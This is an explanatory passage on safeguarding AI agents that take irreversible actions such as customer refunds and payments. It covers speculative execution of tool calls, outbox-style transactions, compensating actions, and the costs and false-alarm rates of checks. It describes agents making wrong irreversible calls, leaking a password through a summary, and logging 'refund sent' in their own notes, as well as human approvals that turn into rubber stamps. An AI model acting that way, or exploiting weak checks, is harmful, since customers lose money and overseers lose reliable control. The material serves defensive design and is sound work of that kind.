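Predicting several actions ahead has the same problem as long rollouts. *AOSpec* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that predictions of an agent's next action were right 20.9% of the time, but predictions of its next five actions were all right only 1.2% of the time. The system therefore picks a slow action that the agent will probably need, instead of predicting the whole sequence. It runs that action in an isolated copy of the environment and uses the result only if the agent later chooses the same action from the same starting state. It can also let the agent continue from a predicted tool result, but it discards that work unless the real result is identical. On replayed records of agents' work, the whole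 system cut delays by 11.8–32.5%.

None of this is safe for the refund itself. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SPECMEM*, simulated an agent that predicts tool calls from a user's past ones and may run them before the main model has confirmed them. On average, in each series of 400 calls, they counted these wrong irreversible actions:

| Rule for running a predicted call early | Wrong irreversible actions |
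|---|---|
| Run every prediction | 124 |
| Run irreversible calls only if the match with a past request is close | 40 |
| Never run irreversible calls early | 0 |

The zero follows from the rule, so the informative figure is the number of correct calls the rule delayed. About 41 per series had to wait for confirmation, while about 214 harmless ones still ran early. Confidence is a poor substitute for this rule, because in a test with a real model's calls, some wrong predictions came from past requests with a similarity score as high as 0.9995. A customer who asks for a refund in the same words as last month may be asking about a different order.

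*Speculate with Memory* (2026) also allows early work only on steps, such as looking up a page, that have no side effects. *Speculate While You Reason* (2026) suggests that early actions with side effects would need further safeguards, such as a trial run, a way to roll back, or a person's confirmation.

Stopping only at the irreversible step can even save time. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small model does the routine lookups and stops before the first action that would change a record. A much larger model then reviews the work and approves the action or replaces it. On airline customer service tasks, the pair had the same 86.0% success rate as the large model alone and took 41% as long. On harder business tasks, the small model made more mistakes, and the pair succeeded 10.5%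 of the time, compared with 15.2% for the large model alone.

When the large model also reviewed lookups or replies to customers on a set of retail tasks, the work took 2.5 to 3 times as long and succeeded less often. This is good evidence against checking everything. But the faster version sends its replies without review, and a message telling a customer that a refund is on its way can't be undone once the customer has read it.

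### Transactions and what they cannot take back

A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) extends this to an agent's whole task. The agent changes files in a private copy, while its emails, payments and other outside effects wait in an outbox. When the work is ready, the software checks it as a whole, then either releases everything or discards it. This can catch problems that no single step reveals, such as an agent reading a log that contains a password, summarising it, and posting the summary to a public chat.

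In a test of 45 tasks with a hidden risk of this kind, an unprotected agent did the damage every time. Existing kinds of defence prevented it in 14 tasks, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. Cordon's makers built the tasks around the risks it checks for, so it may not do as well on other tasks. An outbox is also awkward when the agent needs an outside response before it can continue. If the email to the customer has to include the payment company's reference number, the payment must leave the outbox first, and the task becomes two transactions.

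Once a payment has gone out, the software can't undo it. The most the shop can do is take a compensating action, a new step that makes up for the old one. Database engineers call a series of steps, each paired with its own compensating action, a saga. How much such an action repairs depends on how far things have gone:

| What the agent has done | Possible repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted an email | Delete it | Nothing |
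| Sent a payment that hasn't settled | Cancel it | Perhaps a fee |
| Sent a payment that has settled | Ask for the money back | The customer may refuse or have spent it |
| Sent an email that the customer has read | Send a correction | The customer may already have acted on it |

The second and third rows describe the same action, an hour or a day apart. MemTX, like many such systems, labels each tool once as reversible or irreversible, so the label doesn't change when a payment moves from the second row to the third. A cautious operator would label the payment irreversible from the start.

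The table also suggests that the email confirming the refund should come last, after the software has checked the postcondition, because it is the hardest step to repair. A compensating action needs a check too. Suppose the payment record seems to show two refunds, but one is a display error. If the agent charges the customer £60 to recover the second refund, it takes money that the customer never owed the shop.

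### What the checks cost

The fastest checks add almost no time. In database tests by Zheng and colleagues, a typical write that checked its own conditions took 0.19 milliseconds, and an unchecked one took 0.22. Reviews by a language model are slower and also cost money. For the airline checks in *Think Before You Act*, the estimated cost per task was $0.0017 with a model specialised in yes-or-no questions and $0.0231 with GPT-4.1. Either cost is trivial for a £60 refund, but not for a lookup that an agent makes thousands of times a day. The longest delays come from waiting for an outside event that the check depends on. If the warehouse scans returned parcels only in the evening, honest customers wait all day for their money.

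The share of alarms that are false rises as invalid commands become rarer. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands, of which 10 are invalid. At the rates Althoubi measured, the full check would catch nine or ten of them but also flag 99 valid commands, so about ten alarms in eleven would be false. The two parts of the check that examine only the command's form and whether the tool exists would catch five of the invalid commands and raise no false alarms. Althoubi therefore recommends letting those two parts block a command and having the other part only warn.

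Strict checks also stop good actions. Althoubi built a cautious file editor that refuses an edit unless it can confidently identify where the edit belongs. It made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials. But when the file had changed since the agent read it, the editor completed only 51% of edits correctly, compared with 98% for a looser method that silently put 2.3% in the wrong place. The looser method may be better for a draft that someone will test, but not for a file that goes straight into use. Some checks flag too many good actions to be worth using. The developers of the airline checks left out one meant to catch agents that give up too early, because it flagged 26% of the hand-offs in conversations that had otherwise gone well.

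If the postcondition check only looks for "refund sent" in the agent's own notes, it is as useless as checking the backup schedule was. A second check helps only if it can fail separately from the first. Two independent checks that each miss one bad refund in ten will together miss one in a hundred, but if both read the same outdated copy of the payment record, they may still miss one in ten.

People also treat forecasts as facts when they approve an agent's actions. Suppose a supervisor has to approve 200 refunds a day, and 199 are in order. After a few weeks, she reasonably expects the next one to be fine and clicks "approve" without opening the record. Her approval is then a forecast, but the software stores it as though she had looked. Even this kind of approval takes time. Cordon's makers report that tasks took about a quarter less time with their system, but they left out the time spent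 waiting for approvals.

The shop could ask her about fewer refunds by having the software check the scan, the amount and the earlier payments. She would then need to see only large refunds and those with a missing or contradictory record. The screen should show the current records next to the agent's request so that she can compare them before she decides.
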